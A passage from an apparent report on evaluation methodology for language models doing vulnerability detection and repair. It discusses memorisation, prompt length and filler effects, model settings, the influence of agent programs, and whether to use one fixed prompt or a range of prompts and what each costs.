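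Memorisation can also look like an interaction between prompt and model. If one model's training data included the published fix for a vulnerability and another's didn't, a CVE description may lead the first model to reproduce the fix from memory, while the second has to work it out. Neef and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing four vulnerabilities disclosed in September and October 2025, probably after the models' training data ended. They argue that memorisation is unlikely because no model found the earliest-disclosed vulnerability. This is weak evidence, since a model could have memorised the other three but not that one.

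Zibaeirad and Vieira's newer vulnerabilities offer a more direct check for memorisation. With Think & Verify, the models detected 57.9% of the older vulnerabilities and 67.5% of the newer ones, but the share of repaired code that they judged correctly fell from 57.7% to 51.0%. The average of the two rates barely changed, from 57.8% to 59.3%, so most of the apparent improvement on new vulnerabilities came from answering "vulnerable" more often. The higher detection rate is therefore weaker evidence than Zibaeirad and Vieira suggest that the models reasoned instead of remembering. Still, the similar averages give no sign that memorisation had raised the scores on the older set.

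A more detailed prompt is usually longer, and a crossed design doesn't separate the effect of detail from the effect of length. One remedy is to compare the detailed prompt with one padded to the same length with filler, but Brittlebench shows that the choice of filler can matter a lot. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the question lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0%, while adding five spaces at each end made no difference. Both additions have the same number of characters and neither adds information, so length alone can't explain the drop. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell only two points with the quotation marks and rose slightly with the spaces.

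The "model" in an experiment is often a model with particular settings. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it scored 74.0% on the original questions, below the 81.5% of the much smaller Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's sensitivity to wording may also depend on that setting. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only slightly reduced its average drop in score from typos, missing words and extra spaces, from 2.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

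For agents, the software around the model can matter more than the prompt. Wei and colleagues ran three models in three agent programs and again counted successful repairs.

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 43 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 49 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 40 | 6 |

Gemini led DeepSeek-R1 by eight repairs in SWE-agent, nine in OpenHands and 37 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-R1 failed 224 times in Claude Code and ran out of time in 218 of those cases. Wei and colleagues suspect that Anthropic optimised Claude Code for its own models, but they couldn't check because the program is closed source. Anyone who tested DeepSeek-R1 only in Claude Code would conclude that it can hardly repair anything.

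Neef and colleagues ran Claude, Codex and Gemini in their makers' own programs and the three open-weight models in opencode. Their comparison between models is therefore also a comparison between programs. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because each model's program stayed the same across prompts.

### One fixed prompt or a range of prompts

Evaluators have no settled rule on whether every model should get the same prompt. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, presents the case for using the same prompt and the case for varying it by model in its *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends scoring all models in the same way but says the choice of prompts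 can depend on the purpose of the test.

Using a single fixed prompt takes little effort, is easy to repeat and gives every model the same information. It also prevents an evaluator from searching for a prompt that favors one model. However, a model may score low because the evaluator's wording works badly for it, and that score is little evidence of what the model could do with a better prompt.

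The Network's guidance favours adapting the prompt to each model when the purpose is to find out what the model can do at its best, for example to judge how dangerous it could be in an attacker's hands. The Network asks evaluators to document every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also warns of overfitting, in which the prompt fits the test so closely that the score overstates the model's ability.

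Overfitting is a particular risk when evaluators try many prompts and report the best result. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and reporting the score on another. They also need to put equal effort into prompting every model, because a model tested with 50 prompts has an advantage over one tested with two.

A third option is to give every model the same range of prompts and publish all the results, as Zi and colleagues do when they plot each model's score against the amount of detail in the prompt. The comparison is fair in that every model gets the same information, and the curves show whether one model needs more of it than another. Only this option can measure the effect of specificity, because a single prompt has no second level of detail to compare it with, and prompts adapted to each model change the information and the model together.

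The meaning of such a range depends on how the prompts were chosen. Keller and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is less certain because the benchmark is a sample. The same distinction applies to prompts. Ten paraphrases are a sample of the many ways to phrase a request, so their average has a margin of error as an estimate for other phrasings. Detail levels such as "no line" and "exact line" are chosen deliberately, so an average over them depends on which levels the experimenter included. It is better to report each level separately.

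The main argument against a range is its cost. In PATCHEVAL, one attempt at a vulnerability cost an average of $0.023 with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and $2.93 with the same model in OpenHands. Running four prompts three times each on all 230 vulnerabilities would cost about $63 with the model alone and about $8,100 with OpenHands. Human review adds more work when no program can score the answers, as in the WordPress experiment, where two of the researchers had to go through all 360 reports.
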